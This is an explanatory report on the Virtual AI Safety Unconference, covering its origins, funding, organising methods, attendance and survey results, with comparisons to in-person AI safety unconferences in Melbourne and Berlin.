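# The Virtual AI Safety Unconference (VAISU): how it was run and what organisers and participants reported

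## Why VAISU was started and who paid for it

The Virtual AI Safety Unconference (VAISU) is an online event for researchers in AI safety, the field concerned with preventing AI systems from causing harm, and for people who want to join them. It ran in 2023 and again from 23 to 26 May 2024. At an unconference, participants propose and host the sessions, instead of organisers choosing the speakers. Linda Linsefors, who started the series, described the format in *AISU 2021* (Linsefors, 2021), her announcement of one of VAISU's predecessors. She called it a "participant driven symposium" and had participants settle the programme at the start, so that it would reflect their interests at the time. A session could be a brainstorm, a project launch, a debate on a contentious topic or a technical review of finished work. Participants could also ask to be taught a subject, and anyone who knew it could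 offer a session.

Linsefors has a PhD in physics and came to AI safety through an internship at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research organisation in Berkeley. In a fundraiser, AI Safety Camp credits her with starting the camp itself, the support organisation AI Safety Support, and VAISU. The camp is a part-time online programme in which teams spend about three months on AI safety projects. *Invitation to lead a project at AI Safety Camp* explains that in the January to April 2026 round, project leads bring the ideas and pick their own team members. Linsefors ran the camp for several years with Remmelt Ellen. She recruited her successors there, and the camp was also a source of money, as described below.

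### From TAISU to VAISU

The series began in person with the Technical AI Safety Unconference (TAISU), held on 22–25 August 2019 at the EA Hotel in Blackpool, England. The hotel houses people working on projects linked to effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time. Web-TAISU followed online on 13–17 May 2020, and the AI Safety Online Unconference (AISU) on 23–28 April 2021; the dates come from AI Safety Support. Linsefors had limited TAISU to technical work because the hotel was short of space, and Web-TAISU was mostly a hurried adaptation to the pandemic. By 2021 she and a co-organiser, Aaron Roth, saw less reason to restrict an online event, so they dropped "Technical" from the name and welcomed any topic related to AI safety. In *AISU 2021* she also thanked Roth for reminding her that it was time for another event, which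 suggests how much the series depended on her initiative.

VAISU came two years later. A user named Nguyên announced it on the Effective Altruism Forum in posts dated 20 and 21 June 2023. Both posts also appear on Linsefors's forum page, which lists pieces she co-wrote as well as those she wrote alone. Orpheus Lummis announced the second edition on 13 March 2024. A smaller successor, the Minimal AI Safety Unconference (MAISU), keeps the open schedule and the link with the camp. *MAISU 2026* lists its dates as 24–27 April 2026.

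AI Safety Events, Lummis's organisation, lists a separate series with a similar name, the "AI Safety Unconference", at the machine learning conference NeurIPS in 2018, 2019 and 2022. When Linsefors called AISU the third AI Safety Unconference, she was counting only the ones she had helped to organise.

### The proposal of February 2023

In *Project Idea*, published four and a half months before the first VAISU announcement, Linsefors (2023) proposed a larger project, a series of online unconferences for the EA community, each on a single cause. She wrote that she no longer applied for grants because of a past event she was still recovering from, and she invited anyone who liked the idea to apply on her behalf.

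She argued first that there was unmet demand for AI safety events. Every one she knew of drew a massive number of applications, and running TAISU and AISU had shown her that many capable people could not get to existing events because of where they lived. She expected the same to be true of other causes, though AI safety was the one she knew well.

Linsefors chose to meet online to overcome the problem of distance. Paying for flights doesn't help people who can't get a visa or take a week off work. An online event is also easier for everybody else to attend, since people who would never give up several days can drop in for two sessions, as Linsefors had done herself. She reasoned that if nobody has to commit to the whole event, hosts can offer sessions that interest only a handful of people. Online events are also easy to scale. She estimated that one person can do 90% of the work, and she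 had never had trouble finding volunteers for the tasks that must happen at the same time.

She favoured a single cause because people who have already chosen a problem gain more from meeting others working on it. They share enough background for a detailed discussion and might go on to work together. She counted "EA meta" (operations, events and the like) as a cause. She thought letting participants lead suited a movement growing too fast for its leaders to keep track of what everyone needed, since participants can shape an unconference around their needs without the leaders having to know them. An unconference is also less work to run. She thought EA had too few unconferences, though she did not think the format was right for every occasion.

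Linsefors judged from experience, without figures, that online unconferences were better value for money than any other type of event she knew. A year later, in *My guess for the most cost effective AI Safety projects* (2024), she ranked online projects in which a small team serves many people above every other kind, and said she had done no calculations.

Linsefors planned the project as an apprenticeship. A funder would pay for one organiser for a year, and an EA hiring organisation, which she did not name, would find the person. Linsefors would help run the first unconference, following her own method closely. After that, the new organiser could change the method freely and ask her for advice, and would run three or four events in the year on topics of their choice. One had to be the next AISU, on AI safety, unless somebody else organised it first. Towards the end of the year, the organiser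 would judge whether the project was worth continuing. If it was, they would raise the money for it, then either carry on or train a successor.

She put the total at $40,100 to $85,000:

- $30,000 to $60,000 for the organiser's salary
- $100 to $5,000 for web services and other expenses
- $10,000 to $20,000 for Linsefors's own help

Nearly all of the budget is pay. She acknowledged a tension behind the wide salary range. She wanted to compensate the organiser for taking a job with one year's funding and no promise of a second, but she thought the low end was still worth advertising because EAs live in countries with very different costs and the project needed only one qualified applicant. Spread over three or four events, the budget is roughly $10,000 to $28,000 per event.

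### The refusal and her reply

Linsefors had already failed to get funding for an earlier version of the idea. On 19 May 2022, Ollie Base of the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), which runs and funds many effective altruism conferences, turned down her application for event support. She posted the full email under the proposal and answered it point by point for the benefit of other funders.

Base was interested in testing more online events, but preferred to work closely with whoever ran them rather than outsource the testing. Linsefors disagreed, replying that CEA should not be the only organisation experimenting with events.

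Base also lacked confidence in the unconference model, but acknowledged that this could change. Linsefors replied that unconferences are great when run well, and that she knew how to run them. She added that she had also seen poor ones, which might explain the difference of opinion. Evidence from past events could have settled much of this, but there was little of it in 2022. *What we learned from running an Australian AI Safety Unconference*, about an event timed to coincide with a September 2023 conference in Melbourne, notes that few retrospectives of earlier AI safety unconferences had been published. Linsefors could point to feedback of the kind AI Safety Support quotes, such as a TAISU participant's "Best value for money/effort of any conference I've attended yet". Organisers choose which comments to display, so praise like this shows that some people were delighted but not how the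 other participants felt.

Finally, Base expected to fund an EAGxVirtual, a general online EA conference, soon and thought it would give people a good way to engage online. Linsefors liked those events but did not think they could replace events about a single cause. This disagreement could also be tested by asking people who had attended both kinds what each had led to, and in particular whether they had found collaborators at the single-cause event whom they would not have met at the general one.

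Her second answer raised a problem that she did not address in the reply. If unconferences are good only when run well, a plan to produce many of them depends on whether the skill can be taught. A commenter, MathiasKB, liked the idea but thought it would need exceptional execution. Linsefors responded that she had already run such events several times, that not just anyone could do it, and that finding the right person would not be a problem once there was funding. Others in the thread backed her. Severin T. Seehrich, who had attended an online community weekend she co-organised, vouched strongly for her ability, and Chris Leong, who had run two unconferences, said they were very rewarding for the effort involved. These sympathetic readers mostly expressed confidence in Linsefors or in the format, but the plan relied on someone who had not yet been hired.

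### From the plan to the event

It is unclear whether VAISU was the AI safety event that the proposal called for. Its timing and format fit, but the June 2023 announcement does not mention the proposal, and Linsefors had wanted another AISU anyway.

Linsefors came closer to the February plan in late 2023, when she offered the second VAISU, to be held in 2024, as a project at AI Safety Camp. According to *AISC 2024* (Pochinkov, 2023), a list of summaries of that round's projects, she was looking for two people who would run the event and wanted to go on organising afterwards. She would teach them all she could, and they would do all the work. She explained, "I don't want to organise the next VAISU, I want you to do it." She also warned applicants that she had not been very successful at delegating and that key information tended to get lost along the way. This was the apprenticeship from the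 February plan without the year's salary, and it made the 2024 edition a fair test of whether someone else could run the event her way.

### Who paid

There is little evidence of who paid for the 2023 edition. AI Safety Support's *Virtual AI Safety Unconference*, a public donation page, had raised $2,345 of its $10,000 goal at last count. The page does not specify an edition, but it was most likely for 2023. Its description matches the June 2023 announcement almost word for word, including the guiding question of how to make AI systems safe and beneficial "both in the near term and in the long run", which the 2024 organisers worded differently. The page shows no closing date, so some of the money may have arrived later.

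The first VAISU had little money because it raised less than a quarter of its modest funding goal. *Virtual AI Safety Unconference 2024 retrospective*, by Horizon Omega, which co-organised the second edition with AI Safety Camp, lists two staff for the first event but does not identify who paid them. AI Safety Camp was badly placed to help at the time. It had received grants that originated with the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, and after FTX collapsed it set aside $255,000 in case creditors reclaimed the money. In June 2023, the month VAISU was first announced, the camp froze a year's worth of salary for three staff.

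The camp did contribute at some point. Horizon Omega thanks Linsefors and the camp for starting the series and "funding some team stipends", but gives no amount or year. The money more likely went to the 2024 edition, because its organising team was a project team at the ninth camp, which ran in early 2024. That camp had about $99,000 for participants' stipends, left over from a grant-maker, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, but no money for the people in charge. Remmelt and Linsefors (2024) said in *This might be the last AI Safety Camp* that they were organising it without funds (Ellen signs as Remmelt). Linsefors had priced her own help at $10,000 or more in the 2023 proposal, but during the ninth camp she was offering it as a volunteer.

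The first VAISU does not appear to have been funded directly through Manifund, a website where donors fund charitable projects. AI Safety Camp launched its appeal there in December 2023, too late to have paid for the event. The donations on Ellen's Manifund page went to the tenth, eleventh and twelfth camps, and the final report on the tenth lists $189,000 in salaries, stipends, software and reimbursements, but nothing for VAISU. Linsefors (2024), in *AISC9 has ended and there will be an AISC10*, wrote that the campaign had raised just enough to pay the two organisers for one more camp. AI Safety Events separately requested $25,000 to $100,000 on Manifund to cover the second half of 2023, but its main planned event was the next NeurIPS unconference and it did not name VAISU. Manifund donations could still have supported VAISU indirectly. Ellen later reported finding money for back pay as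 well as for the tenth camp's salaries, and back pay for the ninth camp would have covered months in which Linsefors was teaching the VAISU team. Ellen did not say where that money came from.

The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), which supported work on reducing catastrophic risks, granted $10,000 for the 2024 edition. This is the only sizeable sum with a clear purpose. According to Horizon Omega, it paid for more organiser time and for the VAISU Prize, $2,000 for the ten sessions that participants voted best. If the whole prize came from the grant, about $8,000 was left for the organisers. The grant is close to the lowest amount that the 2023 proposal implied for a single event, and it equals the goal that the public fundraiser had missed. The LTFF has since announced that it is closing.

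## How the event was organised and run

The 2023 organisers left little public record of how they worked. The best guide is *Web-TAISU* (Linsefors, 2020), the programme for the online event of May 2020, in which Linsefors explained each step to participants. When she looked for successors in late 2023, she offered them a design she had already run a few times, according to *AISC 2024*, so VAISU 2023 probably worked much like Web-TAISU. The 2024 team kept the basic design and wrote its own software for two of the hardest jobs, making the timetable and introducing people to each other.

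### Recruiting participants and hosts

In *Virtual AI Safety Unconference (VAISU)*, the June 2023 announcement, the organisers asked people to register if they were more than 50% certain to attend. A 50% threshold makes signing up easy, but organisers can't tell from the list how many people to expect, which matters when they are deciding how many sessions to run at once. The organisers also encouraged people to RSVP on the forum LessWrong or on Facebook. An RSVP did not count as registration, but it showed other potential participants who was planning to come. Other participants are the main attraction of an unconference because it has no list of speakers to advertise.

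In 2024 the VAISU team invited people to apply to participate, give a talk or propose a session. In *Register*, a message to a mailing list on social choice (the study of how groups turn individual preferences into a joint decision), Jobst Heitzig (2024) described the event as free, easy to get into and open to newcomers. He was hosting a session where he planned to present a position paper, give a crash course in social choice and then open a discussion, and he asked whether anyone on the list wanted to contribute. Hosts like him brought in people from neighbouring fields whom the organisers might not have reached.

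Linsefors had been stricter in 2019. In *TAISU*, her announcement of the Blackpool event, she required some prior involvement with AI safety so that discussions could start at a high level. The organisers of AISUM25, a 2025 unconference in Melbourne, also selected their participants. According to its *Frequently Asked Questions*, the venue held only about 50 people, and the organisers wanted the right mix of backgrounds and little introductory material. Online events don't have the same shortage of space, but hosts still can't assume that their audience knows the basics. Web-TAISU partly addressed this by letting hosts limit the size of a session and tell Linsefors privately whom they did and did not want there. This let her keep the event open while individual sessions stayed advanced.

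### Collecting session proposals

At Web-TAISU, participants proposed most of the programme in an hour-long video call on the first evening. After introductions, each person in turn either pitched a session or passed. Everyone interested in a pitch waved at the camera, and the proposer then decided whether to go ahead. If so, the session went onto a list in a shared document, where people who wanted to attend added their names. The proposer also noted whether the session needed more than one virtual room and whether to record it.

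Proposers could see from the waving whether they had an audience before they committed to anything, and Linsefors used the names to plan the timetable. She scheduled a second round of pitches two days later, so a conversation on the first day could still turn into a session on the third. She had some ideas of her own in reserve in case people proposed too few sessions, though she did not expect to need them. She most wanted sessions on early research ideas that the host could not yet write up but would like feedback on.

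The 2024 team collected at least some session proposals through the application, before the event. Heitzig had planned his session eleven days ahead. Collecting proposals early gives hosts time to prepare and lets participants state their preferences from a list of real sessions. It also makes the event less spontaneous, unless the organisers hold places open for ideas that come up during it.

At the 2023 Melbourne unconference, attendees planned the programme on the day, in the same hour and a half as arrivals and lunch. They wrote session titles on sticky notes, grouped similar ones, found people to lead them and voted. The organisers wrote in *What we learned from running an Australian AI Safety Unconference* that this stage was "messy / chaotic" and confused both attendees and themselves. Some attendees asked for more structure in advance. Even so, the breadth of the programme and the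 quality of the sessions exceeded the organisers' expectations.

### Three ways to make a timetable

Linsefors made the Web-TAISU timetable herself, using an online poll to find out when participants expected to attend and the shared document to see which sessions they wanted. After the opening call, she had until early the next afternoon to schedule the first two days. She also left spare virtual rooms for anything people thought of later.

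Linsefors set the hours first. Sessions ran from 3pm to 5pm and from 6pm to 8pm British Summer Time, which was daytime or evening throughout Europe and the Americas. The first session started at 7am in California and the last ended at 9pm in Berlin. In Sydney they fell between midnight and 5am. She apologised to everyone outside the two regions and hoped they would find some hours to join. She kept the days short partly because of time zones and partly because online calls are tiring.

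For VAISU 2024 the team scheduled sessions with a custom algorithm instead of relying on the organiser's judgement. Horizon Omega reports that the algorithm optimised the schedule for participants' preferences and availability, over four days and several parallel tracks, but does not explain how it balanced the two. Automation is useful because 40 sessions form 780 possible pairs, any of which could clash for somebody. Vangerven, Ficker and colleagues (2018) studied the same problem at academic conferences in *Conference scheduling*. They assigned talks to rooms and times to maximise attendance, while also working out the best itinerary for each participant. The general problem is NP-hard, meaning nobody knows a method that finds the best timetable quickly in every large case, so organisers usually settle for a good one.

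At MAISU, the smaller successor, anyone can add a session to an open calendar, and hosts choose their own times instead of having them allocated centrally. Linsefors had started from the same idea in 2019, when she promised TAISU participants an empty schedule to fill. Web-TAISU partly followed it too, as she invited latecomers to add things to the schedule directly.

A small invented example shows what any of these methods has to trade off. It is not VAISU's actual algorithm. Suppose there are three sessions, A, B and C, and two time slots, early and late. There are enough rooms to run sessions in parallel, but nobody can be in two at once. The host of A can only do the early slot, while the other two hosts can do either. Five people want to attend:

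- Ana and Ben want A and B, and can make both slots.
- Chloe and Emil want A and C, and can make both slots.
- Dev wants only C, and can only make the early slot.

Three timetables use both slots:

| Early slot | Late slot | Ana and Ben attend | Chloe and Emil attend | Dev attends | Total attendances |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | B and C | 2 each | 2 each | 0 | 8 |
| A and C | B | 2 each | 1 each | 1 | 7 |
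| A and B | C | 1 each | 2 each | 0 | 6 |

The last timetable is worse than the first for Ana and Ben and better for nobody. The choice between the other two depends on the aim. An algorithm that maximises total attendance would produce the first, which leaves Dev with no session to attend. If everyone must get at least one session they want, the result is the second, and Chloe and Emil each miss a session. This is a small problem in Heitzig's field, and more computing power can't settle it, because somebody has to decide beforehand how much weight to give Dev's only session. The decision matters most for an online event, where the people who can make only one slot are usually those in distant time zones.

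An organiser working by hand can also ask the host of A to move, an option the table leaves out. If A can go in the late slot, B and C can both run early, and all five people attend everything they wanted, for a total of nine. An algorithm treats the host's availability as fixed unless somebody changes the data. The organiser's advantage shrinks as the event grows, since nobody can negotiate over hundreds of possible clashes in one night.

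On an open calendar, the host of C would pick a time. If A and B were already listed, the host might avoid the early slot so as not to compete with A, without knowing that Dev existed. Hosts can see the other sessions but not the preferences of potential attendees. MAISU's organisers accept clashes to keep scheduling simple, and in 2026 they encouraged parallel sessions.

The methods also differ in how much notice they give. At Web-TAISU, participants could not see the first day's timetable until that day. The 2024 algorithm did not solve this problem. Heitzig warned his mailing list that the schedule would be settled only at the last minute, which made planning hard for anyone short of time. With any method based on preferences, organisers have to wait for participants to submit them, and waiting longer gives more complete data. A session on an open calendar has a time as soon as the host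 adds it, but MAISU's organisers still told participants to expect late additions and changes. In 2025 they also warned that the calendar app updated only when users refreshed it by hand.

An algorithm followed by a human check looks like the best way to schedule an event of VAISU's size. AISUM25 used a version of this for a much smaller group. Attendees pitched and voted, and the organisers then did "some constrained optimisation" to build the programme. The VAISU organisers have not published how many clashes participants had in either year, so the case for this method rests on reasoning rather than data, and it is unclear whether the 2024 software did better than a person with a spreadsheet.

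### Running the sessions

Web-TAISU participants entered the virtual rooms through QiqoChat, an online event platform, held calls on Zoom and wrote to each other on Slack. Linsefors asked them to test Zoom with a friend beforehand and held a drop-in hour before the first call for trying out the software. Anyone who could not attend the opening was to book a call with her, so that she could welcome every participant and explain the practical details. VAISU 2024 had a Discord server for chat. A single server is simpler for participants than several services, but well under half of the registrants joined it.

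The personal calls were part of the work behind an event that looks as if it organises itself. When Linsefors was recruiting two people for 2024, she said they would have to put up with "boring spreadsheet tasks", and she doubted they could automate everything. They would also write instructions for participants, judge whether the text was good enough, and notice problems even when they did not know how to solve them.

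Linsefors claimed in her 2023 proposal that one person can do 90% of the work of an online unconference. VAISU 2023 had two staff and 14 volunteers, which is compatible with her claim because a headcount does not show how many hours each person worked. For example, if the event took 200 hours of work in total, one person could have done 180 of them and the other 15 people an average of 80 minutes each, about enough to look after a session or two.

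Having two staff is harder to reconcile with her claim, because if they shared the work equally, neither did more than half of it. But her claim was about what one person can do, and Web-TAISU is better evidence for that, since she had no co-organiser until 2021. She may have wanted two people for 2024 partly because she was training successors.

The work also grows with the organisers' ambitions. The designer's portfolio page *Art direction* describes a "Vision Lead" at VAISU who made sure the event fulfilled its purpose and also created its logo, branding and graphics. None of these tasks appears in the Web-TAISU programme. The portfolio page gives no year, but its figure of over 350 participants fits 2024 better than 2023. The 2024 team also had to write two pieces of custom software and ran short of time for one of them.

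### Helping participants meet

At Web-TAISU, Linsefors relied mostly on time set aside for talking. Each day of sessions began and ended with a social hour, so that people could choose the one that suited their time zone and sleeping habits, with another hour's break in the middle. In the opening round, participants gave their name, two interests in AI safety and one other interest. In 2021, AISU also let everyone who registered see the others' names, affiliations, locations, biographies and current research, while the organisers kept email addresses and people's hopes for the event private. Participants had to use this list to find their own matches.

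Few people will read 400 entries, so the 2024 team built a recommender system to suggest whom each participant should meet. Horizon Omega says the result was weak because the team had not asked for enough data in the registration form or set aside enough time for the tool.

Even a good matching algorithm would have had little to compare without registrants' answers to questions about, for example, their research topics, their experience or whether they were looking for collaborators. The team could not easily have added these questions later, since it would have had to write to everyone who had already registered and hope for replies. The matching method therefore has to be chosen before the form is written, but a team short of time is likely to do it the other way round because registration must open early. Linsefors's older forms would have been a useful starting point, since TAISU applicants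 had stated which topics interested them most, what they were working on and what they hoped to get out of the event.

VAISU also had a simpler tool, an optional field where participants could leave an email address, scheduling link, Discord name or social media account so that others could contact them. Such a field helps people who already know whom they want to talk to, but not newcomers who recognise none of the names, and the recommender might have helped those newcomers most. There was probably demand for help with networking, since attendees in Melbourne had asked for more structured networking or a way to stay in touch afterwards.

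### Recordings and the session prize

The 2024 team published 23 recordings on YouTube, a little over half of the 40 sessions if each covers one session. Recordings help people who were asleep during a session or had to choose between two at the same time. They suit talks better than discussions, and a host with a half-formed idea may speak more freely without a camera. That is a good reason to let hosts decide whether to record, as Web-TAISU did. There appear to be no public recordings or session list from 2023, so it is hard to say what that year's 41 sessions were about.

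Ten sessions, a quarter of the programme, won the VAISU Prize in 2024. Participants judged the sessions on insight, engagement, distillation (explaining existing work clearly) and impact on research. Winners included Steve Omohundro's session on "Provably Safe AI", the idea of using mathematical proof to guarantee that a system is safe. Jay Luong and Nicoleta Kyosovska won with a choose-your-own-adventure session on conscious AI and public perceptions, and Gergő Gáspár with one on experiments in building local communities. Remmelt Ellen, whose AI Safety Camp was a partner in the event, also won with a session on the limits of controlling artificial general intelligence.

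An equal split of the $2,000 would have given each session $200, a modest reward for preparing a talk, but it may have encouraged hosts to prepare more carefully. The vote was a flawed measure of quality because people can only judge what they have seen. A session at a convenient hour with a large audience had a better chance than an equally good one held in the middle of the night for most participants.

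### What MAISU kept and dropped

MAISU's organisers eliminated most of the work of running the event centrally. In 2025 people could attend without registering, though they might miss important information. Participants used the existing AI Alignment Slack instead of a separate Slack or Discord, so conversations could continue there after the event. It had one channel for logistics and another for introductions. In 2026 hosts had to set up their own video calls on any platform they liked, or could borrow AI Safety Camp's Zoom account when it was not in use. The organisers announced neither a matchmaking tool nor a session prize.

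MAISU's organisers kept the opening session, the long weekend and the freedom to host almost anything related to AI safety, including games and social activities. They advised hosts that an hour is a good length for most sessions and that a talk should leave plenty of time for discussion. Linsefors had recommended that Web-TAISU participants keep all four days free of other work, but MAISU's organisers told people to join as much or as little as they wanted, which suits a schedule that isn't arranged around participants' availability.

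An open calendar can stay empty if everyone waits for someone else to add the first session. VAISU had to find its hosts from scratch, whereas MAISU can draw on its link with AI Safety Camp. In 2025 MAISU's organisers asked every camp team to present its project, and in 2026 they scheduled lightning talks for the teams, so part of the programme was certain before any outsider added a session.

In the lighter format, each host runs a separate call, so there can easily be no one responsible for collecting and publishing the recordings. After the 2025 event, one reader asked where to find them, having seen none on the camp's website or the event's homepage.

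## What attendance, feedback and organisers' lessons show

### Attendance in 2023 and 2024

According to Horizon Omega's retrospective of the 2024 edition, about 280 people registered for the first VAISU in 2023, which had 41 sessions. Nobody appears to have published an attendance count or a survey of what participants thought. The list on Linsefors's Effective Altruism Forum page, which runs to March 2025, includes no account of how the event went. The organisers had asked registrants to be more than 50% certain they would attend. If all of them were, and they predicted their own behaviour well, more than 140 should have come.

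The designer's undated figure of over 350 participants, given alongside a count of more than 40 speakers, is harder to assign to a year. Horizon Events, the name under which Horizon Omega sought funding in late 2024, lists the designer as a member of that year's team. That makes 2024 more likely, and 350 could be an early count of the registrations that eventually reached 400. But the designer may have worked on both editions, and the speaker count would fit either year, so the discrepancy remains unresolved. If the figure is for 2024, "participants" must mean registrants, because far fewer people took part.

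The 2024 edition, which was free and online, had 400 registrants and 40 sessions. Between 140 and 150 people (35% to 38% of registrants) joined the Discord server. Roughly 60 to 100 (15% to 25%) took part in sessions, though some of the other registrants may have watched the recordings.

Registrations rose by 43% between the two years, while the number of sessions stayed almost the same. Whether more people took part in 2024 is unclear, because there is no turnout figure for 2023. Attendance would have fallen if the share of registrants who turned up dropped by more than 30%.

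The event had 40 sessions for 60 to 100 active participants. If each session had a different host, 40% to 67% of participants were hosts. The true share is uncertain, since one person can host several sessions and two people can share one, but the event clearly did not rely on a few speakers addressing a large audience. The sessions must also have been small enough to suit discussion. People who answered the organisers' survey had attended an average of 4.5 sessions each. If every active participant did the same, the average session had about 7 to 11 people, and fewer if those who didn't answer the survey attended less.

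### The 2024 survey

Nineteen people answered the survey. They had benefited mainly from new connections, from the opportunity to present or run a session, and from learning in general. They also rated the event's counterfactual value, meaning what it was worth to them compared with what they would otherwise have done. Horizon Omega published the ratings as percentages, which convert to people as follows:

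| Rating | Share | People |
|---|---|---|
| "A game changer for my career or otherwise" | about 11% | 2 |
| "Significantly more valuable than the counterfactual" | 21% | 4 |
| "Somewhat of a net positive" | about 63% | 12 |
| "A waste of time" | about 5% | 1 |

Eighteen of the 19 respondents were positive, most of them mildly. In its funding proposal a few months later, Horizon Events told donors that "95% reported net positive value". This is accurate, and the proposal referred readers to the retrospective, but it did not mention that the 95% was 18 people. (It also counted 24 published talks, one more than the retrospective.)

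The 19 replies amount to about 5% of registrants. Between 19% and 32% of active participants replied, which is a better measure of the response rate because people who never came had little to rate. Even so, most active participants did not reply. If there were 100 of them, 18 found the event worthwhile, one did not, and the views of the other 81 are unknown.

Participants chose whether to reply, which probably made the feedback more favourable. Someone who hosted a session and got useful comments may feel obliged to fill in the form, while someone who left after one dull session has little reason to. Disappointed people sometimes reply to complain, so the bias could run the other way, but politeness seems likely to have the larger effect at a volunteer-supported event in a small field. Even a random sample of 19 would be too small to show how rare disappointment was. By the usual 95% standard,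 one negative answer in 19 is compatible with about a quarter of all participants feeling the same way.

Counterfactual value is also hard to judge for oneself, because respondents had to compare VAISU with how they imagined they would otherwise have spent the time. Without the event, a participant might still have met the same collaborator on a forum or learned about the same research agenda from a paper. People also tend to think well of things they have chosen to spend time on. Choosing the top rating also required a forecast, because nobody can know shortly after a conference whether it has changed their career.

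The answers are harder to interpret because the scale mixes two comparisons. "A net positive" compares the event's benefits with its costs, while "more valuable than the counterfactual" compares the event with the next best use of the time. Somebody could choose "a net positive" and still think a weekend of reading would have been better. Twelve of the 19 respondents chose that answer, so it is unclear how many of them thought VAISU was better than their alternative. The six higher ratings are clearer, and they came from between 6% and 10% of active participants.

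Few individual comments are available to add to these ratings. On the fundraising page for VAISU, which AI Safety Support ran, the donor Seth Herd wrote that it was "highly valuable for me" and for the AI safety community. The comment is undated and mentions no session, so it may not be about attending, but a donation is a more costly sign of approval than ticking a box. According to Horizon Events, participants in the 2024 edition also gave a few hundred dollars in total, which shows that some of them valued the event enough to pay for it, although the sum was small beside the $10,000 grant.

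Participants in the unconferences before VAISU left more detailed praise, but only in comments that AI Safety Support had selected, two or three for each event. One TAISU participant said they left with about 20 leads and two projects that seemed ready to start. Another person said that AISU in 2021 was their first AI safety event and turned their "distant fuzzy idea" of contributing to the field into something definite.

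### How many connections the event produced

Horizon Omega estimates that VAISU 2024 led to 30 to 100 new connections between people who expected to stay in touch. It bases this on an average of 1.8 per survey respondent but does not show the calculation. The 19 respondents alone account for about 34 (19 × 1.8), near the bottom of the range. Any higher figure depends on an assumption about people who did not reply.

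Counting connections also requires a rule for duplicates. If Ana and Ben meet and both report it, the survey records two connections for one pair. The 34 connections reported in the survey could therefore represent as many as 34 pairs, if every respondent connected with someone who did not reply, or as few as 17, if respondents connected only with each other and both people in each pair reported it.

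The number of pairs then depends on how many people took part and how sociable the others were:

| Connections made by people who did not reply | Pairs if 60 people took part | Pairs if 100 people took part |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17 | 17 |
| Half as many as respondents, on average | 36 | 54 |
| As many as respondents, on average | 54 | 90 |

For example, the 54 in the middle row is half the total of 34 reports by respondents and about 73 by the other 81 people. Without halving, the bottom row would be 108 and 180, both above Horizon Omega's range, so its organisers probably made a similar correction.

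The middle row, which gives a total of roughly 35 to 55, looks the most realistic. People who made several connections had more to report and more reason to be grateful, so the respondents were probably better connected than the rest. The organisers' upper figure of 100 is possible only if people who ignored the survey made more connections than those who answered it, or if in many connections only one of the two people planned to keep in touch.

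All of these are also intentions. AI Safety Support quotes a Web-TAISU participant who had met people to stay in contact or collaborate with, and who added that "the value of that will strongly depend on whether that actually happens". Horizon Events later described the same 30 to 100 as professional connections formed, which is a stronger claim than the survey supports. The organisers have not published a follow-up showing how many of the pairs were still in touch months later.

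### Two in-person unconferences

The organisers of another event, the AI Safety Europe Retreat, did carry out a follow-up. The retreat brought 67 people to Berlin for three days in 2023, and participants filled an empty schedule with their own sessions. Magdalena Wache, one of its two organisers, surveyed them again four months later. Of the 36 who replied, 26 had made connections they found useful and seven had started research collaborations with people from the retreat. At least one in ten of all participants had therefore started a collaboration.

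At the end of the retreat, nine people said they would start a project because of it. Wache would have guessed that about five would follow through, but more than nine people had started one by the time of the follow-up. The follow-up survey is much better evidence of counterfactual value than a rating on a scale, because it asked about things that had happened, such as applications and collaborations, and Wache left out those that people said they would have done anyway. It still relied on people's own accounts, and Wache called the categories used to sort the free-text answers "pretty subjective".

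The other comparison is with the Melbourne unconference of 2023, described in *What we learned from running an Australian AI Safety Unconference*.

| | VAISU 2024 | Melbourne 2023 | Berlin 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Format | Online, four days | In person, five hours | In person, three days |
| Registrants | 400 | About 60 | Not published |
| People who took part | 60–100 | 41 | 67 |
| Survey replies | 19 | 20 | 36 (after four months) |
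| Replies as a share of those who took part | 19–32% | 49% | 54% |

About 68% of registrants attended the Melbourne event, compared with 15% to 25% for VAISU 2024. The gap reflects the difference in format more than the quality of the events. The Melbourne organisers had timed theirs for people who were already travelling to a conference in the city, and people who have arrived at a venue usually stay, whereas online participants can easily leave. The Melbourne organisers also bought food for all 60 registrants, including those who didn't come. VAISU had no such expense, although its scheduling algorithm may have planned around the preferences of people who never attended.

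The Melbourne survey had no question about counterfactual value, and its results cannot be soundly converted into VAISU's ratings. Respondents rated how likely they were to recommend the event at 7.75 out of 10 on average, and the Net Promoter Score (the percentage answering 9 or 10 minus the percentage answering 6 or below) was 15. If all 20 respondents answered the question, three more people chose 9 or 10 than chose 6 or below. Between 75% and 90% agreed with statements that the event was respectful and inclusive.

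Berlin participants reported an average of 6.7 new connections each, nearly four times VAISU's 1.8, but Wache had asked a different question. A connection in Berlin was another person working on AI safety whom the participant would now feel comfortable asking for a small professional favour, such as half an hour's feedback on a draft. People can feel comfortable asking someone for a favour without planning to stay in touch, so this definition probably produces higher numbers.

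The participants' circumstances differed as well. Everyone in Berlin was either working on AI safety or intending to, most slept in shared rooms, and the organisers set aside time for one-to-one conversations, so people very likely got to know each other better there than they would have on a video call. But the Berlin retreat required three days and travel, while VAISU's respondents made their 1.8 connections in four or five hours of sessions, if each session lasted about an hour. The gap in connections is therefore compatible with Linsefors's belief that online unconferences are good value, but the figures are too rough to confirm it.

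### The organisers' verdict and lessons

Horizon Omega judged the 2024 event "net positive", with significant room for improvement, and considered it an achievement to have continued the series. The "net positive" judgement is plausible, since the grant comes to between $100 and $167 per active participant, which is little for a four-day event if even a few of them found a collaborator. But the grant didn't cover everything. AI Safety Camp paid some stipends, and Horizon Events funded most of its own work that year. The organisers have not published a total cost or an estimate of the hours they spent, so readers cannot check whether the event was worth the money and time.

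Linsefors had wanted someone else to run the series. Her successors held almost as many sessions as the 2023 edition and attracted more registrants, and AI Safety Camp lists VAISU among the projects from its ninth camp that later received grants. Her 2023 plan depended on whether she could pass on her skills. These results are only partial evidence that she could, because Orpheus Lummis, whose organisation ran the NeurIPS unconferences, was already experienced, and Linsefors stayed on as an adviser.

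The first improvement the organisers wanted was a clearer method for managing the event. They did not explain what had been unclear, but key information may have been lost when Linsefors delegated, a tendency she had warned applicants about. A written guide would help with that. It would also help with a risk that Horizon Events named in its funding proposal, which was that it depended on a small team and burnout or an accident could put that team out of action. The Melbourne organisers offered other people their templates, working document and survey forms, which is an easy way to preserve what a team has learned.

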